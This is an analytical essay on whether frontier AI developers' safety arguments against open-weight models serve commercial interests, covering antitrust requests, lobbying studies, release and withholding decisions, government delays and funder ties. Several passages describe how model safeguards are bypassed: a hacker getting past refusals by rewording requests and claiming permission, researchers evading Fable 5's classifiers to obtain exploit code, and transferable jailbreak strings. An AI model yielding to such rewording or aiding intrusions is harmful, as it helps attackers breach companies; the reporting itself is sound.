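Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that harm competition. AI companies say uncertainty about what the law permits keeps them from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what cooperation is allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may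 prevent such tests on unreleased models. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers say privately that company lawyers hold them back from cooperating.

Some AI companies later asked for much more than guidance, approaching both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September 12, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on the pace of development, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse".

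A slowdown agreed among closed developers would not restrict open-weight models, and it could shorten their lag behind closed ones. It would mainly hurt customers, who would wait longer for better models and might pay more if the companies competed less. Four customers made a similar complaint in a lawsuit that September, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had already agreed to slow AI development. Their case rests on the companies' public statements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers. So if the exemption protects the closed developers' market position, it mostly protects them from competition with one another.

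A narrower proposal could affect open weights more. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to give an antitrust exemption to AI companies that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Sharing warnings about hackers would not hold back open models, but sharing information about distillation could. Bloomberg reported in April, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), that the three companies were already sharing information about attempts to distil their models. If the exemption counted distillation as a threat, it would make that cooperation legally safer and could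 lengthen open models' lag behind closed ones. The burden would fall on the Chinese labs that the companies accuse of copying them, and on customers who use those labs' models.

Supporters of open models have also asked for antitrust relief. After the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them, a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) asked for safe harbours, which are kinds of cooperation that the authorities promise not to challenge. The investment firm wanted these to depend partly on market power, arguing that startups can least afford lawyers for every joint project. This would help the companies a16z invests in more than it would help Anthropic or Google. Each side asked for the exemption that suited it, though either could be good policy. Lawyers also disagree about whether honest safety cooperation needs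 an exemption at all, a question that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to several contributors in November.

### What the Federal Trade Commission is investigating

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic concern possible violations of consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive treatment of customers, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, but the subpoenas do not concern the charge that the two companies are suppressing competition, and neither account mentions antitrust or open weights.

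*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 26 the agency also ordered Anthropic executives to testify. The investigation could still produce useful evidence by accident, since internal messages about safety incidents might show whether executives privately believed the warnings they gave in public. The agency is unlikely to publish such messages unless it goes to court.

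### Studies of industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how AI companies might capture US policy, a more systematic approach than following individual bills. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials think about, and 13 named direct advocacy. Much agenda-setting never appears in lobbying reports because it can happen through conferences, research and conversation. The study records what these well-placed people believed in 2024 but cannot show how often they were right. People who study capture may also be especially ready to see it.

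In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge examine technologies that companies present as protecting the public, such as encryption, model evaluations and alignment techniques, and consider how each could help a company deal with the law. Some could put a company's handling of data outside existing rules. Others could lead regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. Their argument is legal and conceptual, and they don't measure how often companies use the technologies this way. If Yew and Judge are right, a company may talk about safety to avoid regulation, whereas critics of closed developers usually accuse them of doing so to bring regulation about. A company could do both at once, opposing strict rules for itself while encouraging limits on Chinese rivals, but evidence that it does one doesn't show that it does the other.

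The largest of the three studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that only the companies can supply. It analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, after excluding short comments, form letters and duplicates. The researchers used a language model to extract the citations, then compared them across types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

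Companies cited less than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and civil society groups gave 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but that share was not reliably different from other groups' shares. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, only ten of which were businesses. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let industry dominate the evidence.

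The result is reassuring about comments, but citation counts measure influence only roughly. An official may learn more from one test result that only a company could have produced than from twenty published papers. The researchers also left out attached reports, which could contain much of a company's evidence. They did not record whether a commenter supported or opposed a rule, so the study cannot show who wanted limits on open weights. They also could not tell whether the evidence changed any regulator's mind, since many of the proposals had not led to a rule.

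Research on other fields suggests that influence is hard to trace even when researchers can examine a final rule. Tran and colleagues cite studies in which businesses influenced the final text more than other commenters did. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

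It is just as hard to tell whether spending affected the White House's decision in August 2026 to leave open models unrestricted after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported record lobbying in the spring and did not get restrictions, but this does not establish that their money achieved little. Nobody outside the lobbying meetings knows how hard they pushed for restrictions, or whether the administration would have decided differently without Nvidia and Microsoft on the other side.

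## What developers release and what they withhold

Companies' decisions about releasing models are public, unlike some of their lobbying. They usually give a reason, and some of these decisions cost them money. A company mainly worried about dangerous abilities should withhold them even from paying customers. It should also be willing to release an old model's weights once people can download an equally capable model elsewhere. A company mainly interested in profit should sell each model as early as it can and never release the weights.

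### OpenAI before and after it had a product

OpenAI's founders discussed closing their research years before they had anything to sell. In January 2016, a few weeks after the organisation's launch, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk and other founders about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system very quickly becomes far more capable. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind, so it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer (Internal Tech Emails). Musk replied "Yup" (OpenAI, 2024). Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes" (VentureBeat).

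Sutskever was not writing for the public, so the email is good evidence that safety was one reason for closing. But OpenAI chose to publish it while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, and the same post says that the founders decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit company. (A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.)

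The first real test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI knew others could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers "more time to have a discussion", an early form of the time-window argument. It released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August and the full model in November.

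By August, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. People had rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, and that of the next-largest version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

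OpenAI delayed the model, looked for harm and published the weights once others had built larger models, which is close to what a company worried about safety would do. It also gave up little by waiting, since it sold no language models. OpenAI's August follow-up notes that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the large versions of a similar model, and they had no product to protect. Three signatories of OpenAI's original post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. They were making a time-window argument before they had a closed model to sell, which counts against the idea that they invented it to protect their sales.

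The next model was a product. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an online service and kept the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons:

1. Selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large that few companies could afford to run them.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas it could not change who had access to a published model.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld a text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. The two decisions were consistent, because OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and could cut customers off. But OpenAI listed money first among its reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model, and that reason has held up best. OpenAI has still not published GPT-3's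 weights, although other companies now routinely host larger open-weight models and anyone who wants to misuse a text generator can download a much better one.

OpenAI also acknowledged mixed motives in 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size and design from the model's technical report because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In its 2024 comment to the Commerce Department on open weights, OpenAI made the time-window argument, suggesting that a developer that found a severe risk might warn infrastructure operators or limit access. But OpenAI also said that it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky at the time. By the company's own assessment, then, catastrophic risk was not the reason to keep GPT-4 closed in 2024. A better reason was ordinary misuse, such as the state-backed hacking it had shut out.

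In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model that July but postponed it for more safety tests. It trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the copy still fell short of the company's "High" risk level. It released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on August 5. This was the right kind of test for open weights, since outsiders can retrain them, but briefly delaying a free model loses little revenue, so the delay is weak evidence of concern about safety.

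The decision to publish gpt-oss was largely commercial. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, calls it a strategic response to open-source competition. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told Fortune (2025) that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use its online service, such as a bank that keeps its data on its own machines.

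### Anthropic and Mythos

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, even an old one. But it has also withheld dangerous abilities from paying customers, most clearly in 2026.

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model's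 safety documentation without selling the model. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

General customers waited nine weeks for a model with abilities of the same class, Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9 for $10 and $50 per million tokens. Vetted security teams got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards removed. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, also went to the older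 model, so Fable 5 was less useful to paying scientists.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $11.5 billion, or nearly $900 million a week. If selling Mythos to everyone from April would have raised revenue by 5%, Anthropic gave up roughly $400 million in sales over those nine weeks, and perhaps $200 million in profit. The 5% is a guess, and the true figure could be close to zero if the company lacked the computers to serve more customers. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to remove it from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. A company short of computers might reserve an expensive model for a few large customers even if it had no safety concerns.

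That explanation fits the limited access to Mythos Preview better than the classifiers. Sending a biologist's question to a weaker model saves some computing, but a company that only wanted to save computing could have raised the price or limited usage. The restriction on hacking has also outlasted the initial surge in demand. In October, Anthropic replaced its programme for security professionals with three tiers of access, and customers still had to qualify for the fullest hacking abilities half a year after the first announcement.

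The third classifier looks for attempts to distil Fable 5 and sends those requests to the older model too. The motive for this safeguard is harder to determine, because distillation could both spread abilities without safeguards and produce cheaper competitors, as Anthropic later acknowledged in its prospectus. It fits both a safety motive and a commercial one.

### Followers and leaders

Gordon reports in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* that Helen Toner gave a commercial explanation of who publishes weights at a conference in July 2025. Toner said that a leading company can sell access to its valuable model at a premium, while a company that cannot compete at the frontier can publish its model to show how advanced it is. Chinese companies have had further reasons to publish. For example, Alibaba's executives argue that its open Qwen models bring customers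 to its cloud service.

Meta fits part of this account. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended publishing the Llama models partly by saying that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Untangling AI Openness*). In 2026 Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. But Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described Meta in July as still trying to catch up, so Toner's account alone would have predicted another open model.

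One possible explanation is safety, which Zuckerberg cited. Meta's new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had also co-written the nonproliferation proposal that Toner criticised. The other explanation is that Meta had started spending far more on AI and wanted to keep the results to itself. Meta first defended openness by pointing to its business model, so a change in its business plans could end the policy even if the danger stayed the same.

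Google keeps its Gemini models closed, including old ones, and publishes a separate family, Gemma, which draws on the same research. Much like OpenAI since gpt-oss, it builds models for publication and withholds the ones it sells. Publishing only Gemma limits the risk from open weights, because Gemma is less capable than Gemini, and it also protects Gemini's sales.

Musk's company xAI has come closest to releasing the weights of old models on a schedule. It published Grok-1's weights in March 2024, 17 days after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning openness, so the timing helped his case. In August 2025 it published those of Grok 2.5, which it had already replaced with better models. Companies can evidently publish a superseded commercial model, but xAI was behind the leaders at the time and had less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic.

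Moonshot publishes its best models, but it tried to withhold one ability by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. That cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking than anything Moonshot had published before. Giving up performance that security customers would have valued is consistent with caring about safety, but Moonshot also had a commercial reason to look responsible, since Washington had spent the summer discussing whether to restrict its models. Moonshot published the weights in November, 12 days after it started selling access, so customers got the risky abilities first and defenders had very little time to prepare.

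### Why old models stay closed

Keeping a model closed is hardest to explain on safety grounds when open-weight models have already matched it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, remains closed even though the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched it on AISI's simulated networks.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man in Addis Ababa with modest skills who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten requests, and the man got past each refusal by rewording the request and stressing that he had permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, which anyone can run at home. If so, publishing Opus 4.5 would add little to the risk of ordinary hacking. Keeping it closed also did little to prevent these attacks, although the developer of a closed model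 can at least ban the user's account.

Some safety reasons for withholding old weights remain. An open-weight model that equals Opus 4.5 at hacking could be worse at biology, and few public tests compare the two there. Old weights could also help people attack current models. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of downloadable models often worked on closed ones too. An attacker with the weights of Opus 4.5 could search for such strings automatically and then try them on its successors, which probably resemble it more than a Chinese model does. This second reason gets weaker as current models resemble the old one less, and it is hard to believe it still applies to GPT-3.

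Trade secrets are a better explanation for withholding recent models. A model's weights reveal its size and internal layout, which its successor may share. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Goldman cites, said OpenAI deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components so that it could publish something useful without revealing the methods behind its best models. Opus 4.5 was not built for publication, so its weights may reveal more. But OpenAI described GPT-3's design in a 2020 paper, so there isn't much left to hide. Withholding weights to protect trade secrets also protects a firm's market position.

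Companies may also withhold weights because they fear lawsuits. Authors and publishers have sued OpenAI and Anthropic over the text they used for training, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case about pirated books. Anyone who has a model's weights can search it for memorised passages without the filters that a closed service applies. The company also could not recall the released copies if a court ordered it to withdraw the model. But legal risk does not rule out publication, since Meta published Llama models while authors were suing it.

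Cost is a weaker explanation for withholding models. A release requires staff time, and a careful company would repeat the kind of tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, but these expenses are small for a company with billions in revenue. Anthropic is already paying to store its weights, since it has promised to preserve those of every model it has released for as long as the company exists.

Making distillation harder is also a weak reason to withhold a model's weights once an equally capable open-weight model exists. Someone with the weights can generate unlimited training text and see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, without an account that the developer could ban. But they can already do this with the open-weight model. The reason is stronger for a closed model that is still ahead of the open ones.

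Publishing an old model such as Opus 4.5 could reduce a company's sales even if customers can already get a free equivalent such as GLM-5.2. Customers who have tested their software with Opus 4.5 would have to test it again with GLM-5.2, which discourages them from leaving Anthropic. If other companies could host Opus 4.5 itself, those customers could switch to a cheaper host and change almost nothing, so Anthropic would lose that protection, at least for that model.

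No single reason explains every case. Protecting trade secrets and preventing attacks on successor models could justify keeping Opus 4.5 closed for another year or two. For GPT-3, the most plausible remaining reasons are legal risk and a general habit of withholding things, neither of which has much to do with safety. OpenAI and Anthropic could clarify their positions by saying when they would publish an old model, or what danger they think publishing it would still pose.

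### Terms that forbid training rivals

The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using the companies' models to develop competing ones. A customer that trains a competing model on the outputs breaks the contract even if the new model is harmless and has excellent safeguards.

These terms closely fit the commercial motive. A term written for safety might forbid anyone to train a model with dangerous abilities, or to release one without testing it. It would not need to mention competition, and it could stop applying to a model's outputs once open-weight models had matched that model. The actual terms have no such limit. They also restrict American startups, although Anthropic's stated reason for blocking the distillation of Fable 5 was that developers in authoritarian countries were copying its models.

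Such clauses are common in software contracts, so they are weak evidence of whether a company also cares about safety. Some developers that release their model weights use them too. Meta's early Llama licences forbade using the outputs to improve other language models, and Meta later allowed it on condition that the new model's name began with "Llama". The licence for Grok 2.5 forbids using it to train other general-purpose models. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a standard licence with no such restriction, and DeepSeek expressly allowed distillation of the model that changed Altman's mind. Companies seem to restrict outputs most tightly when they think a rival could use something in the model against them.

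### When the government held back closed models

In June 2026, the US government delayed the release of closed models on safety grounds, which the companies themselves had used to justify keeping models closed.

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

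The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

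Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, the first time the government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI started a limited preview on June 26. Roytburg and Nolan report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that the company gave the government customers' names and received feedback on them. After CAISI tested the models, OpenAI released them to the public on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with officials. A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI clearance, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the talks were voluntary (*Scoop*, 2026).

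Both companies objected, but to different things. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be fair, transparent and set out in law. It argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". After the dispute ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

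In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Advocates of open weights say much the same about closed models. OpenAI also gave its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so it did not attribute the whole delay to the government.

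Anthropic based its defence on marginal risk, saying that people could already use other models, including a free one, to do everything Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. That is a reasonable standard, but Anthropic would have to accept it for open-weight models too, so an open-weight model that only matches what people can already download would pass. In its post, Anthropic did not ask for limits on Kimi K2.7, even though it had just found that the model could do what had got Fable 5 suspended. A company looking for a chance to attack open models could have used that finding.

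These objections are weak evidence of motive, because a company that cared about safety and one that cared about profit would both resist a delay they thought pointless. Anthropic's continued support for a legal power to block releases is somewhat better evidence, since it had just lost sales to a crude version of that power, though a clear law would also protect it from another sudden order. Investors did not treat the delays as good for closed developers. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that they were "hugely bearish".

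### Predictions and conduct

| Conduct | If safety is the motive | If profit is the motive | Which it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays GPT-2, then publishes it (2019) | Delay, then release | No reason to publish, but little to lose | Safety, weakly |
| OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 (2020) | Keep control over misuse | Sell early | Both |
| OpenAI never publishes GPT-3 | Publish once better models are free | Keep closed | Profit, or legal caution |
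| OpenAI tests and then publishes gpt-oss (2025) | Test before release | Publish to meet competition | Both |
| Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from general sale for nine weeks (2026) | Withhold from customers | Sell early, unless short of computers | Mostly safety |
| Anthropic blocks hacking and most biology in Fable 5 | Withhold from customers | Sell the full model | Safety |
| Anthropic blocks distillation of Fable 5 | Slow the spread of dangerous abilities | Slow competitors | Both |
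| Anthropic keeps Opus 4.5 closed | Publish, unless other dangers remain | Keep closed | Both for now, profit more with time |
| Meta moves from Llama to the closed Muse Spark (2026) | Close as danger grows | Close as spending grows | Both |
| Google publishes Gemma and keeps Gemini closed | Publish only weaker models | Publish only what does not hurt sales | Both |
| xAI publishes Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 | Publish old models | Publish while behind, for attention | Both |
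| Moonshot reduces Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability (2026) | Remove dangerous abilities | Avoid a ban | Both |
| Closed developers forbid customers to train rivals | Forbid dangerous models only | Forbid competing models | Profit |
| Anthropic and OpenAI object to the June 2026 delays | Object if the delay prevents no harm | Object to lost sales | Both |

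## Who funds the organisations that warn about open weights

Research institutes, university centres and campaign groups also warn about open weights, and most of them have no model to sell. But many get much of their money from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so critics suspect that money given for AI safety ends up helping particular companies.

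### The Politico reports

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, with nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for developers of advanced AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

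Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that licensing would entrench the leading companies because only some companies could cope with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship has no policy agenda, does not choose fellows for their views on long-term AI risks and does not steer them towards particular offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity. That would tend to attract people who were already worried about those risks, although it did not require fellows to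 share that worry.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had not been actively involved in choosing or placing fellows and that money did not motivate its views. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not startups, because their systems are less dangerous. This is a fair point about most startups, but not about one trying to publish a model close to the frontier.

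The think tank RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. That April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several people a licensing plan meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers had already received it, and asked the recipients of his email to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said the plan was not yet final and that strict guidelines stop funders from influencing RAND's analysis. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, said it had complete discretion over its research. The Center for a New American Security, a smaller recipient, said it takes no institutional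 positions on policy.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, described growing concern inside RAND about this work. RAND answered that its job is to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). A letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress.

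That is good evidence of influence, but on open weights the order only told the Commerce Department to collect opinions. That consultation led to the department's 2024 advice against restricting them.

### Ties to Anthropic, and what people did about them

When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and took a seat on OpenAI's board. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, has since gone to work for Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, followed to help design Claude's character and described the move in *Leaving Open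 Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

| Tie | What people did about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic | Moved a stake of about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025 | The vehicle has more to spend if Anthropic prospers |
| Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board | Held no financial interest, and left the board in 2024 | Personal connections |
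| Matheny sat on the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors | RAND reviewed the seat for conflicts, and Matheny gave it up in December 2023 | Personal connections |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president | Disclosed it, and later left Open Philanthropy | Former colleagues still make grants |

Moskovitz had promised in 2023 to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) also describes the transfer of the shares. The transfer made it harder to claim that he was funding safety research to get richer. But a person can care as much about a charity's budget as about a private fortune, so it reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. Other philanthropic investors also own parts of Anthropic, and they told ImpactAlpha that they were prepared to sell if the company failed to live up to its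 values (*With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*).

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relevant relatives, partners, close friends and former employers at least once a year. The organisation's lawyers can recommend disclosure, an independent reviewer or recusal. Coefficient discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards and forbids them to trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary of the policy covers staff but does not mention donors' investments. It also describes no individual cases, so outsiders cannot tell how often staff have recused themselves from grants that affected Anthropic.

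Some critics also object to government appointments. Matheny, who had founded CSET, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the same centre. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz alleged in 2024 that AI companies were using such appointments to advance an "anti-competitive agenda". Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

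Chip controls can lengthen the lag, so they do help closed developers. But the last version of the Biden rules, from January 2025, also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published weights. It is therefore unlikely that the rules were written to protect Anthropic from open-weight competitors.

### The money from Anthropic's share sale

The founders' pledges could make these conflicts much larger. All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In May 2026, Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each* valued each founder's fortune at about 1.7% of the company. Anthropic went public on November 19 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the founders' percentages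 had not changed, their pledges were then worth almost $170 billion, though new shares will have reduced the percentages slightly. By comparison, Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its history, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

Much of this money may go to causes other than AI, since donors who share Coefficient's outlook also pay for malaria nets and animal welfare. Some of the pledges may not be kept. Critics cited by Fortune (2026) say most signers of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, have not yet followed through.

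Still, even a small share would change who pays for outside scrutiny of AI companies. Transformer's article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Karnofsky as writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which publishes estimates of the lag, does accept money from large AI companies. It is not obvious which way that would push its estimates, because a closed developer could use a long lag to argue that the window is valuable or a short one to argue that it is closing.

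Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But a funder independent of Anthropic's management can still depend on the company's share price. The Next Web warned in September that if AI shares fell, the budget for examining AI companies would shrink just as the case for examining them grew stronger. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the sale and stood about 45% above it on December 4, according to Fortune. On the same assumptions, the value of the founders' pledges rose from under $145 billion to almost $210 billion in about two weeks.

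### "Propaganda or Science"

In *Propaganda or Science*, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) looked for signs that funding had distorted research on open weights. 1a3orn followed the citations about biological weapons in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). That paper concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

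1a3orn thought the evidence should show that a model gives attackers information they could not easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what holds them back. If laboratory work and materials account for 99.9% of the difficulty, a model that supplies all the knowledge removes only the other 0.1%.

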